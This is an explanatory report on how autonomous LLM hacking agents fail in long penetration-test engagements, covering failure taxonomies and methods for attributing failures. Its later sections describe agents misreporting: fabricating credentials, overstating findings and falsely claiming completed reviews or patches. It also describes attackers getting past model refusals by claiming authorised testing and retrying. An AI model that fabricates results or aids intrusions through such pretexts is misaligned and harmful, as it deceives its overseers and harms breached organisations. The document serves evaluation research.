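# How autonomous hacking agents fail in long engagements

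## What an autonomous hacking agent does in a long engagement

An autonomous hacking agent is a language model that breaks into computer systems by running security tools itself. It chooses an action, runs it, reads the result and chooses the next, without a person approving each step. Researchers and security firms run such agents in authorised tests and on practice networks. Attackers use them too. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of export controls on advanced AI, describes operators who built control software around a commercial coding agent and told the model that its work was defensive security testing. An engagement is one whole attempt against a target, from the first look to the stated objective. In a long engagement, the agent may work for many hours across many machines, and an early mistake can spoil work it does hours later.

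### The stages of a break-in

The job comes from human security testers. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to breach a system using the tools and techniques a real adversary might use. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *CHECK penetration testing*, compares it to a doctor's check-up that finds high blood pressure before it does harm. NIST, the US standards institute, divides a test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting in its 2008 guide. The goals, rules and scope are set during planning, before anyone touches the target. The scope is the set of systems the testers may touch and actions they may take.

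Discovery and attack can be divided into smaller steps. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai et al., 2026) follows one attack from end to end. In the first step, reconnaissance, a program crawls a public web application and finds a debugging page. The page has a flaw (a vulnerability) because it passes a visitor's text to the server as a command. Exploiting the flaw gives the attacker a foothold, the ability to run commands on that server. The attacker then raises privileges, going from limited rights to full control of the machine, and moves to other hosts on the internal network, including an application server and a database server. The attack reaches its objective when the attacker controls the whole cluster.

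Real tests move back and forth between phases. NIST's testing guide draws a loop from the attack phase back to discovery because an exploit often gives the tester new information rather than full control. A password found on the third machine, for example, may give the tester more access to the first. When one flaw proves impossible to exploit, the guide advises trying another, and most tests look for combinations of weaknesses that give more access than any one alone. According to the guide, scanning shows only that a flaw might exist, and an exploit is needed to confirm it.

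### The loop, the model and the harness

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a network connection or run a program itself, so the harness does this for it. The harness is the software around the model that supplies tools, memory, instructions, budgets and stopping rules. In 2023 people still did much of this work by hand. In *PentestGPT*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked a model for the next operation, carried it out themselves in a controlled environment and fed the outcome back. An autonomous agent goes through the same cycle with the harness in place of the people.

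1. Reading: the harness puts together a text with the objective, the scope, the available tools and what has happened so far, and sends it to the model.
2. Choosing: the model writes some reasoning and a request, for instance to scan a particular machine.
3. Acting: the harness passes the request to the tool, which usually runs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment for executing commands.
4. Observing: the harness captures the tool's output as text and adds it to the record, and the cycle starts again.

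Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an account of the company's hosted service for long-running agents, reduces the third step to sending a tool's name and an input and getting back a string of text. If the machine running the tool fails, the model receives an error message, which is also text. The agent's only view of the network is therefore what its tools print and its harness keeps. The trajectory is the full ordered record of reasoning, actions and outputs in one run, and it is the main evidence for judging the agent afterwards.

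Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the context window is the limited number of tokens a model can read at one time. Anthropic notes in its guidance on managing context that an agent in a loop keeps producing material that might matter for the next turn, so in a long engagement the harness has to leave something out. It can delete old tool outputs or have the model replace them with a summary, which is called compaction. Both methods require guessing which tokens later turns will need, and Anthropic warns that this is difficult. A username that looked useless in the first hour may be needed in the sixth. The harness can store the full log outside the window, but this only helps if the right entry is retrieved when it is needed.

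At any point, the agent needs the engagement state, meaning the hosts, routes, credentials, open sessions and access it has now, and the paths it has already tried. This differs from the trajectory, which only grows. If a session opens at step 40 and is dead by step 90, the trajectory still contains the line recording that it opened. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) built an agent that keeps its state in a separate database, with dated entries for hosts, services, credentials, sessions and vulnerabilities.

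A test score depends on both the model and the harness. In the same work, Deng and colleagues took the older PentestGPT system, which solved 27% of a set of 104 web-hacking puzzles with the model GPT-4o, and added missing tool documentation and usage instructions. The score rose to 38%, a gain of 11 percentage points. Replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5 in the original system raised the score to 42%, a gain of 15 points. A harness feature that helps one model may also be unnecessary for a later one. Anthropic found that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up tasks too early as it neared its context limit, and added context resets to the harness to prevent this. Claude Opus 4.5 did not wrap up early, so the resets were no longer needed.

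### Puzzles and practice networks

Most published scores come from one of two kinds of target. A capture-the-flag task is a self-contained hacking puzzle whose solution yields a secret string, the flag. It is easy to grade, but its designers ensure that a solution exists, usually along a single path. Deng and colleagues point out that a real system may have no exploitable flaw, or may require a search across a large attack surface to find one.

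A cyber range, a simulated network built for attack and defence exercises, comes closer to an engagement. The eight ranges of Liu and colleagues contain 156 internal hosts in several network layers. Many services have no flaw, the attacker cannot reach every machine directly, and some ranges include honeypots, which are decoys meant to catch intruders. The best of the six systems they tested, GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness, solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the tasks that start from a foothold inside the network. With hints, such as which pages were vulnerable or how the network was laid out, it solved 33.0% and 46.3%. A good part of the difficulty, especially on the web, seems to lie in finding where to attack, which a puzzle with one known target hardly tests.

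### Why length is a difficulty of its own

Suppose an engagement has 32 steps, the length of a simulated corporate attack that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses, and a single failed step ends it. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole engagement succeeds with probability *p*³².

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 32 steps | Chain length at which success drops below half |
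|---|---|---|
| 95% | about 19% | 14 steps |
| 98% | about 52% | 35 steps |
| 99% | about 72% | 69 steps |

The last column uses a formula from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), in which success falls to a level *s* after roughly ln *s* / ln *p* steps. An agent that gets nineteen steps out of twenty right will look competent in any short test, but it will fail four out of five of these engagements. Raising per-step accuracy from 95% to 99% is hard to notice on short tasks, yet it lets the agent manage tasks about five times as long.

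Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the formula assumes that reliability per step is constant and independent, and that the model never corrects itself. Neither assumption describes a real engagement well.

Steps differ in difficulty, so two agents can have the same final score but need different remedies. An agent that is 95% reliable on each of 32 steps finishes about 19% of the time, and so does one that is 99.9% reliable on 31 steps and 20% reliable on the other. The second agent needs only the one skill it is missing, but an evaluator cannot tell from the final score which agent is being tested.

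Errors can also lead to further errors. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best of that group, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns. The researchers then edited the models' earlier answers to contain more or fewer mistakes. The more mistakes a model had in its history, the worse it did at turn 100. Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before answering did not show this effect. The experiment shows that accuracy can fall over a long task even when every step is easy. But the task is artificial and the models date from 2025, so it gives little indication of how badly the problem affects a current agent inside a network.

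Repairing errors improves an agent's chance of finishing. If the agent with 95% reliability per step notices and fixes four out of five of its errors, its effective reliability rises to 99%, and its chance of completing the chain rises from 19% to 72%. Hacking leaves many chances for repair, since a failed exploit often wastes only time and another route may be open. Agents have also become better at repair. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper from the research organisation METR, compared failed runs of an older and a newer model and found the newer one much more able to adapt to a mistake instead of repeating it. But some errors can't be repaired. A crashed server may stay down, and an agent that has recorded a false belief as a fact has no reason to go back and check it.

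How these effects balance out in practice is still disputed. METR measures a task's length by how long a person takes to complete it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failure for each minute of task length fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve did. On that model, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks completes a quarter of its two-hour tasks. Ord took the fit as a hint that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. In 2026 he instead concluded that the failure rate falls as a task goes on.

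Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that a curve of success against task length cannot show whether agents become less likely to fail as they work. If each task has a constant risk of failure per minute, but the risk is higher for some tasks than others, the long tasks that agents solve will be mostly low-risk ones. The average curve then flattens, so agents appear to become steadier over time even though they do not.

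Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. If the risk of failure is constant within each task, two runs of one task should both succeed as often as a single run succeeds on tasks twice as long. In an earlier release of METR's data, Zhao estimates that double successes were more common than this for all five frontier models, which suggests that the risk rises during a task. But the estimate rests on assumptions that cannot be checked against the data, and human time may be only a loose measure of difficulty. In a later release, the result also depends on how METR obtained the human times. For now, an evaluator has no good reason to assume that an agent is less likely to fail once it has survived twenty steps.

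Longer tasks seem to cause different failures as well as more of them. Deng and colleagues read 200 records of failed attempts by five penetration-testing systems. On web puzzles that take one to three steps, better tools would have resolved 68% of the failures. On a practice network of five Windows hosts, where an attack needs five to ten steps, 79% of the failures persisted regardless of the tools, because of problems with planning and keeping track of the attack. The two sets of targets differ in more than length, so the number of steps may not explain the whole change.

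### Failures of the agent and failures of the test

The failures that matter most in long engagements are these:

- A false finding is a vulnerability, credential or fact that the agent reports and the evidence does not support.
- In a false success claim, the agent states that it completed a step or the whole objective when it did not.
- Context loss means that the agent acts as though it did not know a result that it had already obtained.
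- Fixation means that the agent keeps varying one unsuccessful tactic and never changes its broader approach.
- A stall is a run that ends without success after a long stretch with no new finding and no new approach.
- Trouble with tools and environments arises when the agent picks a sensible action but cannot operate the program or misreads an unfamiliar system.
- Noise, damage and ignored limits cover an agent that sets off alarms, breaks things or leaves its scope; the NCSC remarked in March 2026, as *Sovereign by necessity?* reports, that current models' attacks tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect.

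Some runs fail because of the test rather than the agent. The target host may crash. The company that serves the model may refuse a request under its safety rules, in which case the run measures the company's policy instead of the agent's skill. The run may also use up its budget of tokens, time or money while the agent is still making progress. These endings can be hard to tell apart from the outside. In an early version of Anthropic's service, a bug in the harness, a lost network packet and a dead container all looked the same to the engineers watching.

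When a run ends because the host goes down or the token budget runs out, the agent may still be the cause. Its own exploit may have crashed the host, or it may have spent half its tokens on a dead end. Evaluators need rules for excluding runs, and sometimes they can rerun the task with the constraint lifted. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives a clear example. The six longest tasks in AISI's set of self-contained cyber problems would each take a human expert an estimated eight hours or more. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. When AISI removed the cap, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt.

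## Reading failed runs and assigning causes

To find out why an agent fails, an evaluator chooses which runs to study, records how each one ended and how far it got, and then names a cause. Each step affects the final counts. *Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules used to compare two versions of PentestGPT on public practice machines.

### Admitting runs and naming outcomes

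Lovelace and colleagues count a run as evidence about the agent's reasoning only if the target worked as intended and the run ended because of the agent's own behaviour. This rule excludes the failures described earlier that come from the test itself, such as broken targets, policy refusals and budgets that run out too soon. Some of their early runs stopped because the model's provider restricted high-risk security work. The researchers recorded these as provider failures and later obtained approved access.

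Leaving runs out of an analysis changes the sample. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied command-line programming agents, using seven models in three harnesses. Of a possible 5,040 runs, 1,197 ended abnormally or never finished. To compare the systems fairly, the researchers then kept only 89 of the 240 tasks, which left 1,794 runs. If long tasks crash a harness more often than short ones, a filter like this removes many of the runs that matter most for long engagements. Evaluators should therefore publish how many runs they excluded for each agent, and why.

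Lovelace and colleagues give every admitted run one of four outcomes:

- Success: the agent completes the stated objective, and the record contains direct evidence, such as the contents of a proof file.
- Stall: the agent runs out of new findings and new approaches, as described earlier.
- Generation failure: the system produces no task that anyone could carry out, and one retry does not help.
- Aborted: an outside problem stops the run, which then does not count against the agent.

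Stalls take the most judgement to identify. Under these rules, trying another username, path, word list or command option does not count as a new approach. The researchers decide whether a run has stalled by reading the end of its record, and they keep that part so that others can check the decision. A fixed limit on unproductive steps would be easier to apply, but it would also cut off an agent working through a slow but sensible attack.

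### Scoring progress from direct evidence

Many failed runs get part of the way, so evaluators break each target into subtasks. For the 2023 PentestGPT study, Deng and colleagues divided 13 practice machines into 182 subtasks. Three certified testers independently attacked the machines and wrote down their routes, and the researchers adjusted the list to allow for different valid solutions. Lovelace and colleagues prepare their checklists from at least two published solutions before reading any transcripts. They give credit only when command output or other direct evidence shows that the agent completed the subtask.

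An agent's own statements are not enough to establish its progress. Zhao and colleagues found that 26% of programming agents' failed runs contained a claim of success backed by fabricated evidence. An evaluator who judged progress from the agents' summaries would score some of the worst runs as the best. Direct evidence of progress is also limited, because it doesn't show whether the agent worked out a step or remembered it. The machines that Lovelace and colleagues used all have public solutions, which may be in the models' training data.

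The way evaluators count subtasks also affects how capable a system appears. *VulnBot* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a system of cooperating agents five times on each of 33 tasks. With Llama 3.1-405B, the system completed 69% of the subtasks in at least one of the five runs. Counted over all five runs, the figure was 50%. The system completed only 30% of the whole tasks, so a reader who sees only the 69% figure will think it was much closer to finishing an attack than it was.

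### Labelling causes

After a run's outcome and progress are recorded, two people usually read it separately, label what went wrong and compare their labels. In their 2026 study of penetration-testing agents, Deng and colleagues examined 40 failed runs from each of five systems. Two researchers developed the categories as they read, a method known as open coding, and settled disagreements by discussion.

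Discussion produces one label per run but hides how often the readers disagreed. A common measure of agreement before discussion is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of runs on which the readers agreed, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each reader uses each label. If two readers agree on 85% of runs and chance would give 50%, kappa is 0.7. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

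Zhao and colleagues report high agreement on their main labels, with values between 0.78 and 0.94. But their dataset held more than 63,000 steps, too many to label unaided, so Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels with supporting evidence. Two people then checked each failed run and made the final decisions. Because both started from the same draft, they would probably agree more often than two people labeling from scratch, including where the draft was wrong.

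Using a model as the only judge carries more risk. *AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) asked eight models to diagnose faults in short invented records, once with a list of labels to choose from and once without. Agreement with the intended labels could change substantially without the list. This evidence is limited because a model also wrote the records and the correct answers, and the rule that matched free answers to labels may have caused part of the change. Still, an evaluator can easily run the same judge with and without the list to check for this effect.

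A judge also needs to know what the agent was supposed to do. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening part of a run and asked whether the run was already beyond recovery. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but it caught only 18% of the unrecoverable runs when it saw just the task's name, and 29% when it also saw the main requirements. For failures caused by ignoring a requirement, the share it caught rose from 3% to 22%. A judge of a hacking agent would presumably need the objective and the scope for the same reason.

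### Three studies of failed attacks

Three studies supply most of the published failure counts for hacking agents. The 2023 PentestGPT study covered 195 trials with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard. *VulnBot* reports that 203 of 220 experiments with two Llama models failed. The 2026 study covered 200 failed runs by five systems. The table places similar categories side by side under the names the researchers gave them. The first two columns of results give counts, and the last gives percentages of the 200 runs.

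| What went wrong | PentestGPT study, 2023 | VulnBot study, 2025 | Five systems, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost earlier information | Session context lost: 74 | Session context loss: 86 | Context forgetting: 18% |
| Wrong command or failing tool | False command generation: 55 | Failed tool: 40; failed command parameter: 39 | Missing tool or incorrect syntax: 26% |
| Misreading or missing knowledge | False reading of scan output: 40; false reading of source code: 37; cannot craft valid exploit: 34 | False output interpretation: 18 | Output parsing or knowledge gap: 16% |
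| Stuck, or a poor choice of path | Deadlock operations: 45 | Deadlock operation: 11 | Premature commitment: 16%; exploration-exploitation imbalance: 12% |
| Stages did not join up | No separate category | No separate category | Multi-step chain failures: 12% |
| Other | No separate category | 8 | No separate category |

The categories in the first row differ mostly in name, and so do "false command generation", "failed command parameter" and "incorrect syntax". "Deadlock" differs in substance, because it records that the agent got stuck but not why. Lovelace and colleagues treat getting stuck as an outcome, which they call a stall, and they include fixation among its possible causes. Premature commitment means the agent pursues one path deeply before it has looked around enough, and so misses easier ones. Exploration-exploitation imbalance is the opposite mistake, in which the agent keeps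 doing reconnaissance and never attacks. Neither has an exact match in the older lists, where a run of either kind might have counted as a deadlock.

The totals aren't directly comparable either. The counts for the six causes in the PentestGPT study add up to 285 across 195 trials, so some trials must have received more than one label. Lost context made up 26% of the labels but was a factor in up to 38% of trials. The counts in the VulnBot study add up to 202, one short of the number of failures, which suggests one label per run.

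Context loss was the leading cause of failure in both older studies, but *VulnBot* uses the label for two different problems. Of its 86 cases, 46 occurred during reconnaissance, the first phase. Kong and colleagues explain that the models often misunderstood the user's initial description in this phase, for instance by not running a full scan. That is a failure to follow instructions, and "context loss" better describes the later phases, when the models forgot machines they had already scanned. Those phases account for the other 40 cases, or about 20% of all failures, which is close to the 18% in the 2026 study.

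The 2026 study groups its categories into two kinds of failure. In a Type A failure, or capability gap, the agent names the right attack but can't carry it out, for example because it gets a tool's syntax wrong. In a Type B failure, or complexity barrier, the agent has adequate tools and knowledge, as its earlier successful commands show, but loses its way among the possible paths. Type A accounted for 84 of the 200 failed runs (42%) and Type B for 116 (58%). Yet the largest single category, missing tools and incorrect syntax, was Type A, so the ranking of causes depends a good deal on how finely the researchers divide them.

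The PentestGPT counts are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4's two most common failures in that study were losing context and being unable to write a working exploit, and both depend heavily on the model. That version of GPT-4 could read at most 32,000 tokens. The 2026 study is a better guide, but it mixes models of different ages, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

### The last error, the most frequent error and the one that mattered

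A failed run usually contains several errors. An evaluator who blames the last one may be mistaking a consequence for the cause, and the most frequent errors may be ones the agent overcame. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs also contained at least one error, so finding an error in a failed run is weak evidence that it caused the failure.

One study of 1,184 failed runs marks three points in each: the decisive error, which in hindsight settled the outcome; the lock-in point, after which no correct recovery follows; and the first visible sign of failure. The median decisive error came at step 7 and the median first visible sign at about step 16, while the median failed run lasted 27 steps. After the decisive error, the median time left for recovery was one step, although in 239 runs it was more than ten.

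In one example, an agent tries to move into a project's directory at step 2. The command fails without printing an error, and the agent assumes that it worked. By step 6, the agent is committed to building a website in the wrong place. The first error message appears at step 23, when the agent tries to save its finished work to the project. Anyone reading backwards from that message would diagnose a problem with the saving tool.

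In this scheme, "unrecoverable" means only that the agent did not recover in that run. It might have recovered from the same state in another run, so the lock-in point doesn't prove that the situation was hopeless.

The second attempt on a practice machine called Tr0ll, in *Big Enough to Break Out*, shows how much the answers can differ. The older version of PentestGPT planned the attack with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, while a person ran the commands and returned the output without giving advice. It completed 7 of 14 subtasks. For roughly the first two-thirds of the run, it kept re-examining the remote-login service and a recording of network traffic as though for the first time. The researchers counted at least three cases of context loss and at least two of fixation. Then the agent made progress and extracted an address from a program. The address was a path on the machine's website,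 but the agent mistook it for a location in the program's memory. It spent the rest of the run in a debugger, and the record stops partway through that work.

Lovelace and colleagues attribute the run's failure to the agent misreading the output and not seeing the path to a solution, even though context loss is the most frequent label. The agent got past its repeated analysis and found the next clue, but it never recovered from misreading that clue.

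Someone using the 2026 categories could classify this run as either Type A or Type B. Forgetting earlier results is a Type B failure, while misreading output seems to belong under Type A. The choice affects whether a developer works on the agent's memory or on how it interprets clues. Misreading is the stronger explanation because it accounts for where the run stopped. But we can't rule out from the record that the earlier repetition made the misreading more likely.

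### Testing a cause by rerunning

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a label taken from a finished record cannot distinguish what caused a failure from what merely occurred alongside it. They propose an experiment instead, which restores the environment to a point in the middle of the run, changes only the history that the agent reads, and lets the agent continue.

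Nobody has published such a test of the Tr0ll run, but the method would work like this:

1. Restore the target and the agent's tools to the moment just after it extracted the address.
2. Let the agent continue several times with its original history, to find out how often it fails anyway.
3. Let it continue several times with a history in which a correct summary replaces the repeated analysis.
4. Let it continue several times with the original history and one added line explaining that the address is a web path.

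If the correct summary makes no difference and the added line does, the misreading is the better explanation. Each version needs several runs because an agent can succeed or fail by luck. The summary also shortens the history, which might help by itself, so Pakhomov and Nijkamp include a control that uses a substitute history of the same length with neutral content. Their list of changes also includes inserting an error where there was none and attributing the same words to a different source, such as a tool instead of the agent.

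The experiment in which Sinha and colleagues edited a model's past answers already follows this logic, but it had no outside system to restore.

Changing the history tests only the effect of what the agent reads. An early error may also have changed the target, for example by locking an account, so that a corrected history would no longer match the network. To measure the error's full effect, the evaluator has to restart the run from a point before it happened. The state an agent inherits can make a large difference. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a test in which programming agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each one started from a correct copy of the project, but 36.5% when they inherited the results of earlier repairs.

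An environment can be hard to restore exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied a test environment in which tools fail at random, then continued the run from each copy, using a fixed program in place of a model. The copies had identical checksums and always agreed with one another, but they departed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 at a 20% failure rate. The copies had not stored the position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers restored it, all 24 matched. The final result was the same in every case and no model took part, so it is unknown how much such mismatches affect a real agent. It is therefore safer to compare a restored copy with the original run, and not just with other copies.

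Some studies change the agent instead of its history, which is easier but less exact. Deng and colleagues added a component that estimates how hard each path is, and reported that Type B failures fell from 58% to 27% while Type A failures stayed the same. These must be shares of the original number of failures, since otherwise the Type A share would have risen. The result is good evidence that poor choices of path cause many failures, but it doesn't show why any one run failed.

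Changes of this kind can also show that fixing a labelled cause prevents fewer failures than the label suggests. Deng and colleagues judged that better tools would resolve about two thirds of the failures on the web puzzles. But the documentation they added to PentestGPT removed only about 15% of its failures, and the tool layer in their newer system removed about 30%, raising the score from 54% to 68%. These figures come from different mixtures of systems and models, and the additions may not have supplied everything that was missing. But a run can also have a second obstacle that the agent would meet only after clearing the first, so a reader labelling the failed run can't see it.

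### Long runs and hard tasks

In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025), failed runs by programming agents were on average between 12.6% and 82.5% longer than successful ones, depending on the harness and the set of tasks. This difference alone does not show that the agents failed because they went on too long, or that stopping them sooner would help.

Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, found that the link between longer runs and failure reverses when the comparison accounts for task difficulty. They studied 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 programming tasks. Difficulty could distort their comparison of each agent's successes with its own failures on other tasks, because hard tasks take more steps and produce more failures. So they also compared successful and failed runs on the same task, and found that the successful runs tended to be longer. Agents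 that gathered information before editing and checked their work more succeeded more often.

The second comparison also has a weakness, which Mehtiyev and Assunção acknowledge. The runs on one task come from different agents, and the better agents may just be more thorough. So the result doesn't mean that forcing an agent to continue will help it, and no one has shown that the reversal holds for hacking. Still, the reversal is reason enough not to treat a long record as a sign of failure, and not to compare run lengths across targets of different difficulty.

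### Logs from a real intruder

Almost all of this evidence comes from tests. In June 2026, the malware research group OALABS published a rare look at agents in real intrusions, *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*. The attacker had installed Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on a server he had broken into. The server's owner noticed, copied the attacker's working directory and gave it to the researchers. The full session logs survived because the agents ran on that machine, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026). The logs include the attacker's prompts, the tools used, the models' reasoning and any policy violations.

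According to SlashGear's *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts*, the directory held more than 1,000 sessions, run with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. These sessions are the material an evaluator needs for the methods above. The attacker pasted in lists of addresses with instructions as vague as "recon this", and Claude found the exposed services, looked up known flaws, wrote exploits and extracted data.

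In the logs, the agents clearly erred in accepting the attacker's claim that he was running an authorised security exercise. Claude flagged policy violations nine times and Codex once, and Help Net Security reports that most of these blocks came when he asked how to make money from the stolen data. The agents often recognised that such requests were unlikely to be part of a legitimate exercise, but he eventually got a list of suggestions. He could keep trying after each refusal, whereas in a test a refusal might have ended the run and excluded it from the results.

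Claude also wrote a report on each successful breach, estimating the data's value in dollars. The logs contain no confirmed sale of the data. One machine held a wallet with about 69.71 bitcoin, worth roughly $4 million, but the key file was encrypted. The valuations are the agent's claims, and a careful evaluator would credit the access and the files but not the money.

The public accounts contain much less about ordinary errors, such as forgotten passwords, misread output and dead ends. The headline figure is at least 14 breached companies, but SlashGear doesn't say how many targets the agents tried and failed to enter, so there is no failure rate to compare with the laboratory studies. The attacker also chose the targets and stepped in with new prompts, which makes it hard to separate the agents' mistakes from his. Any errors the agents made did not prevent these breaches, even though the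 attacker had little skill. Identifying those errors would require applying the same coding of causes to the agents' logs.

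## False findings, invented credentials and false claims of success

A hacking agent also writes an account of what it did, and a client, an attacker or an evaluator will often read that account first. Parts of it may be untrue. These errors do harm after the engagement and also during it, because the agent plans its next steps from its earlier findings, including the false ones.

### Four kinds of false claim

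| False claim | What the trajectory shows | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw that does not exist | The agent reports a vulnerability, but no tool output shows the effect it should have | Repeating the attack next to a harmless request and comparing the responses |
| A credential that the agent never obtained, or that does not work | The password first appears in the model's own text, or no login with it ever succeeds | Finding where the password first appears, then trying it within scope |
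| Public information reported as a secret | The data are real, but the agent never checked who else can get them | Requesting the same data without logging in, and searching public sources |
| A step declared complete without proof | The agent writes that the step is done, but no output meets the step's stated condition | Comparing the state of the target with that condition |

An invented password and an expired one look the same in a report, but they come from different mistakes. If the password never appeared in any tool output, the model made it up. If it came from an old configuration file, the agent found a real password but didn't try to log in with it, which would have shown that it no longer worked.

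Models can also report old flaws as new. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026), a survey of research on the subject, warns that a model trained on the change history of open-source projects may "discover" a vulnerability that the maintainers quietly fixed years ago.

The best-documented false claims of completion come from hacking puzzles. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open-source hacking systems and two general coding agents on the same puzzles, and more than 15 researchers reviewed over 1,500 logs. One puzzle's home page contained an encoded string that decodes to "I'm a Script Kiddie" in curly brackets, which looks like a flag. Several systems decoded it, took it for the flag and stopped. The paper's table of false flags lists 28 cases in six systems, although its introduction gives the number of affected systems as eight.

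Some of these cases were the fault of the harness. In one, the model wrote "flag{...}" as a placeholder, and the harness matched the pattern and submitted it automatically, though the model had not claimed success. Evaluators should check whether a false claim came from the model or the harness, because a stricter matching rule can fix the harness but won't stop a model from mistaking a decoy for a flag.

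### What Anthropic reported about GTG-1002

False claims also occur in real attacks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002, used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

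According to Anthropic, Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally fabricated data. It claimed to have credentials that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. The attackers therefore had to check every claimed result, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The attackers' system confirmed exploits by watching for a signal sent back from the target, and Claude routinely tried stolen credentials on internal systems. Anthropic does not explain how credentials that did not work got past these checks. Claude may have skipped some tests or misread the results, and these two errors would need different fixes.

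Anthropic gives no rates or counts for any of these errors, so "frequently" could mean one finding in three or one in thirty. It also does not say how many credentials Claude claimed, how many worked, which version of Claude was involved, or whether false results caused any of the failed intrusions. In Anthropic's two worked examples, the operators spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing an exploitation sequence and 5 to 20 minutes reviewing a database theft, each after hours of work by Claude. That seems little time for careful checking, but Anthropic does not say how much checking took place outside those reviews.

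A false credential could also have persisted after the session that produced it, because Claude kept files of services, credentials and progress that the operators used to resume work and hand it over to one another. Anthropic reports no case of a false entry misleading a later session. The company could see only the use of Claude, but it suggests that other companies' models probably behave similarly.

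### How often agents make false claims

In *CyberGym-E2E*, Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) gave agents the source code of real programs and asked them to find a flaw, build an input that triggers it and write a patch. The researchers then examined 200 randomly chosen runs by Claude Opus 4.5. In failed runs, they found agents claiming a successful patch without verifying it, even though the agents had a validation script and instructions to use it. The researchers call this capability misrepresentation. They also found selective reporting, in which agents stressed the intermediate steps that had worked and played down failed validation. They do not report how many of the 200 runs showed either behaviour.

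Shi and colleagues calculated their success rates by running what the agents produced. Each task had a limit of $10 and 90 minutes. On the initial 615 tasks, Opus 4.5 produced an input that crashed the program in 24.9% of cases. Its patch stopped the crash in 21.9%, and the program also passed its own tests in 19.2%. GPT-5.4, a newer model, reached 67.9%, 66.2% and 65.9% on the same measures, on an expanded set of 920 tasks. These rates count only successes, so they don't distinguish runs that admitted failure from runs that falsely claimed success.

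Studies outside hacking measure false claims more directly. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' claims of completion with the actual state of the system in two sets of general tasks. False success rates ranged from 13% to 89% across models. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model that reasons at length before answering, had the highest rate in one set, at 79%. Its reasoning tended to justify its claim of completion instead of checking it.

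The most recent figures come from Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked twelve models to review sets of files and report on them. One of the five tasks was a security audit of a billing service, but none involved attacking a system. The researchers used tool-call records to identify the files each agent had opened, counting a file as opened if the agent saw even one line unique to it. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 52.8% of those runs it falsely claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. The table shows five of the models, with 100 runs each.

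| Model | Incomplete runs | Falsely claimed a complete review | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 39 | 1 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 36 | 0 | 25 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 34 | 22 | 3 |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 8 | 54 | 20 |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 31 | 8 | 21 |

Grok-4.6 rarely made an explicit false claim, but it usually didn't tell the reader about the gap. An evaluator who counts only explicit false claims would rank it far too highly.

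These claims can hide real defects. The researchers planted faults in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 77%, but their readers knew about the gap. In a penetration test, an agent's statement that it checked forty hosts and found nothing on thirty of them needs as much proof as a reported flaw.

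Smyth and colleagues made their tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they did most of the tuning with Claude Opus. The rates therefore should not be applied to other work. None of these studies measures how many flaws or credentials a late-2026 model invents during a live engagement, which is the figure an evaluator of hacking agents most needs.

### Proposed causes

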